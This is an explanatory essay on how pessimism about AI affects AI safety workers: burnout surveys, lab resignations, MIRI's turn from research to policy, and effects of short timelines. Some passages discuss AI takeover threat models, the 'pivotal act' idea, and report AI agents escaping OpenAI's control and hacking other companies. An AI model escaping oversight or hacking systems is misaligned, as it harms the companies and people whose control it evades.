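Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, described the survey in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers. His team questioned people who work on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar causes. The number of people who answered each question varied from about 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Respondents were typically aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

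Fifty-two percent of respondents said psychological difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness or productivity, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. When asked to pick the difficulties they faced from a list, the median respondent picked six.

| Difficulty | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
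| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Interpersonal difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Even with a random sample, each percentage would have a margin of error of about ten points, so the order of the top five means little. The gap between those five and hopelessness is too big to be chance. But the list shows only how many people have each difficulty, and Greenberg warns that the most common difficulties may not be the most severe. One person who has stopped trying could lose more work than several who answer emails late at night.

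Greenberg says very few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. People with severe depression may have ignored the survey or already left their jobs. But a survey about the psychological toll of this work probably attracts people who feel it, so the true rates for the field could be higher or lower. The figures also combine AI safety researchers with people such as campaigners against factory farming, who don't expect to die if they fail.

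The main questions covered people's difficulties and what helped, so the answers can't show whether respondents with a higher p(doom) were worse off.

Still, the results fit motivation intensity theory, which predicts that effort collapses only once success looks impossible. Therapists told Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, that some clients feel a kind of high when they first take these dangers seriously. Later they can come to feel that they are in a constant low-grade emergency, check the news compulsively and feel unable to stop working. People in that state seem to believe that time is short and that their efforts matter.

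Greenberg thinks this constant alarm lowers output, arguing by analogy that Olympic athletes who cared only about winning would still rest. The survey supports this view only if respondents can judge their own productivity accurately.

### How much work the strain might cost

One forum writer asked Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, to estimate how much output the AI safety field loses to mental health problems. It estimated 6–7%, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between about 3% and 13%. The writer only skimmed the calculation, but guessed the real loss was larger.

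This is a rough calculation, and nobody has measured the loss. If only the 52% in Greenberg's survey lost output, they would have to lose about 12.5% on average for the total loss to reach 6.5%. That is five hours of a 40-hour week, which is believable for someone who sleeps badly and can't concentrate.

An organisation that runs group therapy programmes for people in altruistic careers says its support could add four to eight productive hours a week. But people who join these programmes probably have more to gain than their colleagues, and the organisation has a reason to report a high figure.

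A reply to the same forum post raised a more basic problem. Someone who believes that AI safety is the most important work in the world may change careers, work long hours and sleep badly because of that belief. The strain reduces their output, but without the belief they might never have joined the field. So even an accurate estimate of the output lost to strain would not show whether pessimism has reduced the field's output overall.

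### Lost hope or ordinary working conditions

Another forum writer argues that burnout and depression in AI safety usually come from a lack of hope, not from overwork. In this view, people become miserable when they expect their work to fail and the failure to kill them. The writer knows many people who took weeks or months off and came back with the same problem, which suggests they needed something other than rest.

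People who relapse after leave have come back to the same short contract, the same manager and the same competition for jobs. Their relapse is evidence against simple tiredness, but either hopelessness or a bad job could explain it.

Greenberg's figures also give some reason to doubt this view. Burnout affected 59% of respondents, while only 29% reported hopelessness or depression. Even if everyone in the second group was also burnt out, about half of the burnt-out respondents reported neither. But burnout was a loose category. For some people it meant a loss of motivation, which lost hope could have caused. People whose burnout came from hopelessness may also have been the most likely to leave.

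A commenter who blames working conditions points out that people in AI safety may find it flattering to attribute their distress to the importance of their work. Long hours, status competition and career uncertainty are more ordinary explanations, and they have plenty of support in other fields. Among conservationists, for example, distress was about five times as strongly linked to effort-reward imbalance as to pessimism about nature.

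Figures from the same discussion suggest that many AI safety jobs are insecure. People who run training programmes expected research fellowships to offer 2,000 to 2,500 places in 2026, many lasting only a few months. One 2025 estimate put the staff of AI safety organisations at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts places over a year and the second counts jobs at one time, but temporary work is clearly a large part of the field. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, recently accepted only 4–7% of applicants. When it followed up 18 fellows five months after their extended funding ended, three were unemployed.

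This makes early-career academics a natural comparison. The journal Nature surveyed about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, and 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. That is close to Greenberg's 45%, although his figure also includes people who had considered cutting back.

Figures for depression are harder to compare. A meta-analysis of studies of PhD students estimated that 24% have clinically significant symptoms of depression, whereas the 29% in Greenberg's survey had only picked "hopelessness or depression" from a list. Greenberg found very few clinical disorders, so his respondents may even be healthier than PhD students, but his test may also have been stricter.

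Similar rates of distress in academia and AI safety would not settle the argument anyway. Another commenter replied that academics suffer from low pay and a shortage of permanent jobs, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety have better jobs but are just as distressed, something else must be contributing, and fear of extinction is an obvious candidate. The disagreement depends on how secure AI safety jobs are, and nobody has published a proper census. It would be more useful to compare people within AI safety who have similar views on the odds of extinction but different job security. If those on short contracts were much more distressed, their employers and funders could do something about it.

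### When distress comes first

Distress could also cause pessimism. The forum writer who blames lost hope suggests two ways for people to check how the two are related in their own case. If they feel hopeless about most plans, including those unrelated to AI, a low mood is probably affecting their view of AI. If they have given AI safety poor odds for years and felt fine, a new depression probably has another cause.

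Valentine, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close ties to the early AI safety movement, suspects that distress affects the whole community. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, written in 2025, he suggests that some people carry pain from very early childhood that they can't recognise as their own, so the world itself seems horrifying to them. When others agree that the situation is terrifying, these people feel heard but not comforted, so they describe it in ever more desperate terms. Valentine speaks partly from experience, and writes in his forum profile that he had used fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

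He accepts that AI may be a real danger and says he is not sure that this process is at work. But he argues that good arguments for the danger can't rule the process out, because frightened people can also be right. He therefore suggests that if the situation in 2028 still feels much as it did in 2025, with doom always seeming imminent, the community should look harder at its own emotions.

The first person to reply to Valentine objected to the test's date, because most people who expect powerful AI soon think the critical period will be around 2032 to 2037. An uneventful 2028 would be consistent with their forecasts and would mostly count against the small group who expected disaster by then.

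Another commenter pointed out that whether researchers are afraid is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous. A researcher who discovers that fear has distorted her reasoning should give her own arguments less weight and rely more on other evidence, but she has not learned that the risk is zero. Some of that evidence comes from people outside the community. Most of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 have no part in the conversations that worry Valentine, yet their median estimate of the risk was 5%. Shared distress might explain some of the gap between their estimates and those of AI safety leaders, but it can't explain why outsiders see a serious risk.

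Emotions can also make people too optimistic. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that for a long time he played down his colleagues' warnings. He believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and told himself that other people would solve any problems in time. If his account is typical, some people estimate the risk as low because they want to keep working.

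Commenters suggested two ways to test Valentine's idea. Researchers could use a standard mood questionnaire, or heart-rate data from a smartwatch, to see whether people feel worse after they become convinced of the danger. They could also check whether people who take up therapy or meditation lower their p(doom). The second test is more informative. If better mental health regularly changed people's forecasts without new evidence about AI, their mood had probably been affecting those forecasts. Valentine liked the idea of running tests but said he was not the right person to do it.

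### Savings and children

Pessimistic forecasts have changed how some researchers plan their lives. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, describes two of them. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to last that long. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason, saying he expects machines to do all the work by the time he could draw on a pension, if people are still around.

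Hendrycks's answer shows that people may stop saving for reasons other than pessimism. People would not need pensions if AI caused extinction or if it made everyone rich. A psychotherapist who treats people worried about AI describes a similar case, with the details changed. An engineer quit his job at a company that fights ageing because he thought AI would soon either destroy humanity or cure ageing. He also wondered whether there was any point in exercising or flossing.

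A moderately high p(doom) is not a good reason to stop saving. At the leaders' median of 25%, the expected benefit of a pension falls by only about a quarter. Giving up saving altogether would make sense only for someone nearly certain of either catastrophe or abundance. Wrongly failing to save is also a worse mistake than saving needlessly, because it may leave a person poor in old age rather than just short of some spending money now.

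Soares and Hendrycks both kept running their organisations even though they did not expect to need a pension. But they are leaders with public reputations, and junior researchers with the same beliefs may react differently.

Decisions about children can also have more than one motive. Rodriguez says some people in high-stakes careers delay or give up having children to make room for work, because the next few years could be the most important of their working lives. Valentine says others ask whether it is ethical to have children who may not live to grow up.

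### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted the most attention, with posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He was not a safety researcher, so his departure is not an example of one giving up on safety research.

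Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that the researcher objected to the companies' conduct. He thought staff at OpenAI, his previous employer, had not fully taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions, which suggests he thought change was possible.

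Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough", and he wanted them to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument that OpenAI's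 practice of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

Robinson was criticising how OpenAI manages risk, and his argument implies that a more careful company could do better. Someone could agree with him and still put the overall chance of success at 90%.

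Joe Benton's departure from Anthropic is an even clearer case of a researcher leaving an employer but staying in AI safety. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI far more capable than people, and that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that tests how safe AI companies' systems are.

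Bengio made a similar appeal in October, calling on employees who prioritise safety to leave the leading companies and work for a safer future elsewhere. Whether they should depends partly on what they can achieve from inside, and people with the same p(doom) could disagree about that. A careful employee who can change how a company trains or releases its models could make a dangerous system slightly more dangerous by leaving, but if the company overrides her advice because of competition, her presence may mainly reassure the public.

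Many very worried people have stayed. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If concern reliably made people leave, we might expect senior employees to be less concerned. But senior employees also tend to have more influence and more shares, and both are reasons to stay.

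### Telling despair from disapproval

People can leave both because they think success is unlikely and because they object to how their employer behaves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, suspected that other safety staff had left because they shared his view that the company was close to building AI as capable as people and was not ready for it. He also described a chilling effect on attempts to publish research about the risks, Fortune (2024) reports. Someone who leaves for both reasons may think success is unlikely partly because her employer is irresponsible. She might become more hopeful, and just as productive, in a different job.

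Public resignations are a poor guide to how often people leave because they have lost hope. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable departures or mass statements over safety at leading AI companies since 2023, but people who make such statements want to change something. Someone who has concluded that nothing will work has less reason to explain her departure publicly. She may take an ordinary software job and tell her colleagues that she wanted to do something different, much as some burnt-out conservationists quietly give up.

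Counting departures would not help either. Robinson described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years, so a researcher who leaves after two or three years is not unusual. Some departures are also involuntary. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over alleged mishandling of sensitive information.

Employers and fellowship programmes could learn more by asking people who leave whether they would do the same work for a more careful organisation, and checking a year later what they are doing. People who left because of their employer should mostly still be working on AI safety, while those who had lost hope should mostly have moved to something else.

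## How pessimism changed research agendas in AI safety

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders are among the most pessimistic people in AI safety, has publicly explained for years how it chooses what to work on. It moved most of its effort from technical research to campaigning for an international halt to AI development. Its leaders had lost hope in technical research but gained some in governments, and they probably wouldn't have made the change for either reason alone.

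### MIRI's technical research

In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI described how its main work had changed since Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000.

| Period | Main work |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Trying to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible |
| From about 2003 | Studying how to align such AI |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and clear thinking |
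| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions |
| 2017–2020 | Alignment research with much more engineering |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for better plans and debating other researchers |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

MIRI's first change of direction came when Yudkowsky realised he had been wrong to assume that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Later changes also had more ordinary causes. In 2017 MIRI explained that it had wanted since 2015 to explore several research programmes once it could support a larger team. Because MIRI changes direction every few years, it might have done so again in 2023 however pessimistic its leaders were.

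In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, said in a discussion of *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser* that he considers the agent foundations work a clear success. He also thinks a large research project in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing.

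This failure makes it harder to identify the effect of pessimism. It gave MIRI's leaders a reason to think success was less likely, but even an optimist might abandon a project after several years of poor results.

### "Death with dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He argued that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard. Since survival was out of reach, he said, people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

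In "Death with Dignity," Yudkowsky measured dignity by the log-odds of humanity's survival. People could earn it only by making survival more likely, and doubling the odds earned one point. A similar phrase meant almost the opposite in the condor dispute, where it described people who would rather let the species die out than put it in cages.

He offered this measure mainly as a way to stay motivated. Someone who wants to save the world will probably be disappointed, but can still succeed at improving the odds a little, even if everyone dies. Psychologists recommend adopting smaller goals like this when the original one is unattainable, but this one leaves the work itself unchanged.

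Yudkowsky also admitted that his effort had fallen. He had worked hardest when survival seemed to have a chance of around 50%, and had partly burned himself out. Now that the odds looked much worse, he was taking some time off and trying "a little less hard". This matches the logistic curve, on which work does the most good at even odds. His account is also one of the few direct statements by an AI safety researcher that worse odds led him to work less. But he was also tired and had never planned to work at that pace forever.

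Much of the post warned against desperate schemes. Someone with a clever plan might reason that if it can't work, everyone will die anyway, so she should act as if it will. Yudkowsky thought people who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption. If she makes three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, her work has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being useful. He added that in a field this new, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working really has none. He also thought desperate schemes usually do harm, because their inventors dismiss every objection by saying that we are doomed otherwise.

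According to the threshold model, a very low chance of success can justify a long shot, but only if the long shot's best plausible results are good enough. Yudkowsky accepted the low odds but denied that most long shots meet this condition. He wanted people to stay realistic and build skills and resources so they could take advantage of any unexpected good news. He also refused to lie about the odds or break other ethical rules for a plan that would probably fail. His example shows that extreme pessimism doesn't have to make people reckless, although he conceded that some of his admirers might be less careful.

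The post's April Fools' Day date caused confusion about whether it was serious. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether it is a joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!", but then tells the reader to decide by working out what is true. A MIRI colleague later explained that only the title and that answer were jokes, and that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed this explanation.

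Readers reacted to the post in opposite ways. One wrote that it had helped convince them to try to solve alignment themselves, because they could no longer assume that experts would manage it. Another said that aiming for dignity felt like giving up, and that they would not fight nearly as hard for it. These comments suggest that the same forecast can motivate some people and discourage others, but there are too few of them to show which reaction was more common.

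### Whether MIRI had given up

The reply that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed also corrected the impression that everyone at MIRI shared their outlook. About a year earlier, the colleague had surveyed researchers on the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what people intended. Five people at MIRI answered, giving 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

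Five volunteers may not represent the whole staff, but the differences among them matter more than they might seem to. On the logistic curve, the same work would raise the chance of success about eleven times as much at a 70% risk as at a 98% risk. Two colleagues with these estimates could reasonably disagree about how hard to work on alignment, even though outsiders would call them both doomers.

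The reply acknowledged that the people with the most influence over MIRI's decisions thought success was very unlikely and would act accordingly. But it said the claim that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk was obviously false.

The argument continued into 2023, when critics pointed out that MIRI had published little research for several years, partly because it kept much of its work private for fear of helping people build dangerous AI. MIRI's defenders replied that three full-time staff were still working on a surviving part of the 2017 programme, and that agent foundations research had never stopped. Another person familiar with MIRI suggested that a better test was how Yudkowsky and Soares spent their time. Both were regularly working on a technical research agenda in 2020, but neither was in 2023.

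Both sides were partly right. MIRI's leaders had largely stopped doing technical research themselves because they knew of no agenda promising enough to make it a priority. They were still looking for one, and they still wanted to prevent the catastrophe. In psychological terms, they had given up one way of pursuing a goal they were still committed to.

### Playing for the remaining chances

Some people shared Yudkowsky's pessimism but disliked his slogan. A few days after the post, Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, proposed "play to your outs" instead. In card games, an out is a card that could still win for a player who is losing. A player with only one out should plan for the case where that card comes up, because she loses otherwise, whatever she does.

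The two slogans may lead to much the same work in practice. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outside commentary on MIRI's later strategy, treats them as equivalent. The difference is mostly emotional, since Ladish asks people to picture winning and Yudkowsky asks them to accept that they will probably lose.

Ladish's analogy has a weakness that Yudkowsky's warning addresses. A card player can count her outs because she knows what is in the deck, but an AI safety researcher doesn't know whether any particular out exists, and she may convince herself that her favourite project is one. Looking for outs is sensible if she compares several and remembers how unlikely each is, but it becomes one of Yudkowsky's desperate schemes if she picks one and stops checking it.

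### The turn to policy

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) summarised why the institute had changed its priorities. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. They had also become relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

An invented example shows why both changes could matter. Suppose MIRI once thought that its research had a 5% chance of saving the world and that political campaigning had a 1% chance. Research would still be the better choice if only its estimate fell, to 2%, or if only the estimate for campaigning rose, to 3%. If both estimates changed, campaigning would be the better choice.

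MIRI gave several reasons for its new hope. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on TIME magazine's website for a week. The heads of leading AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader asked everyone present for their p(doom). OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released in 2022 and 2023, were also more capable than some MIRI staff had expected, which made the danger look closer.

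MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. It aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and wrote that nothing less would be enough.

### How far pessimism explains the turn

Earlier estimates show that pessimism alone was not enough to change research agendas. In 2014 the Financial Times reported that Soares saw only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, then less so again. MIRI nevertheless devoted most of the following years to technical research. Researchers can therefore continue technical work despite very low odds of success, at least when the alternatives look worse.

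MIRI also doesn't seem to have cut its research for lack of money. It says it did not need to raise money for several years because it had received major donations in 2020 and 2021 and its research ambitions were smaller. MIRI (2025) reports that its annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022 after it scaled back. It seems to have spent less because it had fewer research plans it believed in.

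Changes in personnel are harder to rule out. Malo Bourgon became chief executive around the time the strategy changed, and new chief executives often bring new priorities. But Yudkowsky and Soares strongly influenced strategy before and after the change, and their declining hope in research was public long before Bourgon took over.

Some of Bourgon's colleagues disagreed with the decision. In a footnote to the MIRI update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was still the organisation's greatest strength. She wanted more technical work to support safety standards, and expected persuading scientists and AI companies to achieve more than major regulation in the next one to three years. Her views on what MIRI was good at and how quickly governments would act don't follow from a person's p(doom).

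A reader of the update objected to the pessimism itself, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had tried to find original approaches to alignment and that many of them thought alike. A field can look stuck until somebody finds the right concepts. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. Slow progress by a few people who think alike is therefore weak evidence that a problem is unsolvable. If that is right, MIRI's pessimism may have led it to give up on research too early.

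Yudkowsky has written that present-day civilisation would not solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He and Soares think researchers should first find ways to make people more intelligent, then let those people attempt the problem. Their main reason for stopping AI is the difficulty of alignment. Colleagues who think the field just needs another twenty years can support the same halt for that less pessimistic reason.

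### MIRI's campaign in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 MIRI had about seven people working on communication and a separate team working on AI governance. It continued to support only a small amount of alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI staff drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the governance team's research agenda, compares four possible futures. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but the one where countries build the ability to shut down AI development and then do so.

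The new work required different people, and *MIRI Newsletter 124* (Stewart, 2025) announced that MIRI had hired a former White House official and a data scientist. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, most of it on governance. Each such hire makes it harder for MIRI to return to mathematics, even if its leaders become less pessimistic.

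Money affected the size of the campaign more than its direction. In December 2025 MIRI did not know whether it could hire one or two more people for its communications team or many more. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it then received $10 million from the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. These gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. It has since launched a daily AI news service, and in November 2026 it began an advertising campaign that it plans to run in cinemas and on New York streets.

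In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), a forum user complained that a campaign video appeals to fear of extinction without explaining why superintelligence would cause it, so viewers new to the argument might not learn it. Another user thought the video was fine because many people already distrust AI companies. A practical drawback of changing agendas is that people who are good at decision theory are not necessarily good at advertising.

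A commenter on the 2024 update, who put the chance of doom from alignment failure at about 50%, thought MIRI was overconfident about how hard alignment is. If MIRI turned out to be wrong after years of public campaigning, the public might stop listening to everyone who wanted a pause, including people with better reasons. The commenter thought that a 50% chance was already more than enough to justify a pause, and that MIRI therefore did not need to argue that doom was nearly certain.

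MIRI's message is less hopeless than the book's title suggests. MIRI claims that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Governments could still prevent that. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. But he can be almost certain about what superintelligence would do and much less certain that anyone will be allowed to build it, and that uncertainty gives him a reason to campaign.

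Bad news can even increase this kind of hope. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents escaped from OpenAI's control over the summer and hacked other companies. In the autumn, MIRI wrote that such incidents had helped start a global conversation about AI. Events that make a catastrophe look closer may also make governments more willing to act, so someone's p(doom) could stay the same while the best strategy changes.

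### Pivotal acts

Before MIRI put its hopes in governments, Yudkowsky had a more drastic idea, a "pivotal act" in which somebody would use a powerful aligned AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He thought this would be necessary because even if one careful company solved alignment, another would soon build an unsafe system. His best-known example was an AI that destroys the world's GPUs, the specialised chips that AI needs. He meant this as an illustration of how drastic the act would have to be, not as a plan.

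If governments will never agree to stop AI development, having a single group shut down the others by force may look like the only hope, so pessimism about politics makes this idea more attractive. In April 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that merely planning such an act makes the world more hostile, because rival companies and governments would have good reason to fear the group. They might race to build powerful AI first, or refuse to share information about safety. Critch also expected the plan to damage trust inside the group. He thought many people and institutions could achieve the same result together, for instance if AI developers showed governments how dangerous the technology was and governments then regulated it.

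This objection, like others to gambles that could harm everyone else's chances, matters less to people who think cooperation is already hopeless. But pessimists could create the hostility they expect, and would then feel vindicated.

When MIRI turned to policy, it moved closer to Critch's position, at least on who should act. MIRI wrote that it used to have much more hope in using aligned AI to stop others from building dangerous systems than in an international agreement. It now wants governments to stop them. As its leaders became more pessimistic about alignment, they adopted a less aggressive plan because they no longer expected anyone to have an aligned AI to use.

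### Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky

In June 2022, Paul Christiano, who then led the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. He agreed that AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity. He also agreed that dangerous systems could arrive soon, perhaps without any clear warning that everyone accepts, and that many alignment projects avoid the main difficulties.

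Yudkowsky emphasised that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. Christiano replied that researchers could still learn a great deal beforehand from experiments and failures with weaker systems. He also expected AI to speed up alignment research before it became capable of taking over the world. He thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided, since aligned AI could reduce the danger more gradually by improving safety research and demonstrating the risks.

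These disagreements affect the choice of agenda more directly than a difference in p(doom) would. Researchers who think experiments on today's models reveal little about superintelligence have reason to prefer theoretical work or a halt to AI development. If the experiments are informative, running more of them makes sense even when the chance of a good outcome is low.

Christiano has since become much more alarmed about timing. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he said AI could potentially take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. He and MIRI now both want to stop, although in 2022 they disagreed about whether ordinary research could succeed.

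A commenter on *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* argues that someone with a very high p(doom) might oppose government involvement because they expect it to make things worse, while someone with a moderate p(doom) might support it because it would end a dangerous race. To predict which agenda a person will choose, we need to know how much they think each option would help, which we can't infer from their p(doom).

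### Anthropic's plan for three scenarios

Anthropic responded to uncertainty differently, by planning for three possibilities. In its March 2023 statement of core views, it said that nobody knew how hard AI safety would be.

| How hard safety is | What that would mean | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Existing methods are mostly enough to prevent a catastrophe | Focus on misuse, other social harms and the benefits of AI |
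| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a major scientific effort could prevent it | Find the dangers and develop better safety methods |
| Very hard | Nobody can reliably control AI more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and warn the world not to build it |

This approach suits someone who thinks the problem is either easy or almost impossible, because they should work hard to find out which. The plan also makes pessimism conditional, since Anthropic would join those calling for a halt if the evidence showed that safety was nearly impossible.

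The weakness is that the evidence might come too late. Anthropic acknowledged that a very hard problem could look easy until someone built a very powerful system. A company that sells AI also has a financial reason to conclude that it is in one of the first two scenarios. MIRI's leaders think the evidence already points to the third, at least for current methods.

Anthropic has since moved closer to supporting a slowdown. In June 2026 it said the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, a statement that MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) welcomed. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in a revised filing that AI may imminently cause what the company's safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also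 published a second essay on pacing frontier AI development, which proposes legislation and lists steps the company has taken on its own.

The reason Anthropic gave in June for wanting the world to be able to pause was that alignment research and society need time to keep up with the technology. That is a worry about speed, which fits the intermediate scenario, and it doesn't mean Anthropic has decided the problem is unsolvable. Amodei puts the risk at 10% to 25%, far below the estimates of MIRI's leaders, yet his company and MIRI both now want a pause to be possible. They still disagree about whether anyone should keep building frontier AI until that is possible, and Anthropic continues to do so.

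### What short timelines do to a research agenda

Short timelines can change a researcher's agenda whether her p(doom) is high or low. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the critical period will be over within a year and a 90% chance that it will be over within ten. A one-year project then has a 70% chance of finishing in time, and a ten-year project has a 10% chance. The long project would have to be at least seven times as valuable to be worth choosing, and more than that if we count the other short projects she could do in those ten years.

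Expected timelines for advanced AI have shortened sharply. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about when AI would match human abilities. The median answer was nine years, although one person said 52. In November 2026, many people revised their forecasts after METR, the independent testing organisation, reported on how far AI was automating research inside Anthropic. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) treated the report as strong evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away unless somebody slows development.

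Jurkovic thinks this should change what most people in AI safety do. Non-technical staff should try to win a pause or a much slower pace within 6 to 12 months by lobbying AI companies or the government of California. If a much more serious incident occurs, they should lobby the federal government too. Independent technical researchers should measure how fast AI is progressing, investigate incidents and work out how a pause could function. Some people should keep working on alignment and control, especially of the first AI systems that do research themselves.

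Only some of these recommendations fit the common idea that short timelines push people from theory to quick experiments. Measuring progress and investigating incidents are quick empirical work, but Jurkovic recommends them mainly to support a pause. He sees alignment research mostly as insurance in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

His post is also evidence that people change their forecasts faster than their careers. He complains that most non-technical people in AI safety are not pursuing plans likely to produce results within a year. They may disagree with his forecast, lack the skills for lobbying, or have contracts and grants tied to their present work. His recommendation is one worried person's view of what others should do, and we can't assume that they will follow it.

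Respondents to the February 2026 leaders' survey thought that advocacy, policy and governance, and advocacy aimed at companies deserved significantly more investment. On average they leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI, but almost all of that came from people who expected powerful AI later. These are stated preferences, and the memos circulated before the summit may have influenced them.

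Using AI to do safety research is another response to a lack of time. If AI could do ten years of alignment research in a few months, short timelines would matter less. The leaders at the summit disagreed about whether this is a real strategy or just a hope. A reader of *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* objected that an AI able to contribute much to its own alignment would already be about as inventive as humanity, so the dangerous system would exist before the help arrived. The commentary's author replied that developers could use each system to help align the next, as long as progress was slow enough. Short timelines make automated research attractive, but they also make that condition harder to meet.

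Betting everything on a short timeline is risky too. Mowshowitz thinks there is a substantial chance, though less than 50%, that AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027. He warns that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when events take longer. If every researcher left long-term theory and the critical period came in 2035, the field would have lost years of work it had time to do. A few people should therefore stay on slow projects, even if most of their colleagues are right to leave.

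None of these documents reports how many researchers have changed agendas, so we can't tell how common such changes are. The METR report changed many people's forecasts within a few weeks, so funders could look for an effect by comparing the length and subject of projects proposed before and after it. They should also ask applicants separately about their timelines and their p(doom), since a change in either could lead people to propose shorter projects.

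## Ways of stating the field's prospects

Researchers who choose an agenda partly by their p(doom) must also decide what to tell other people about it. Suppose the head of a safety team thinks there is a 25% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, which was the median answer in the February 2026 leaders' survey. She may have to explain this to her staff, to students who might join the team, and to a legislator. She could promote hope, state the odds bluntly, focus on what people can still change, or replace the single number with a range and a plan. She can do any of these without changing her estimate, but each will work better with some listeners than with others.

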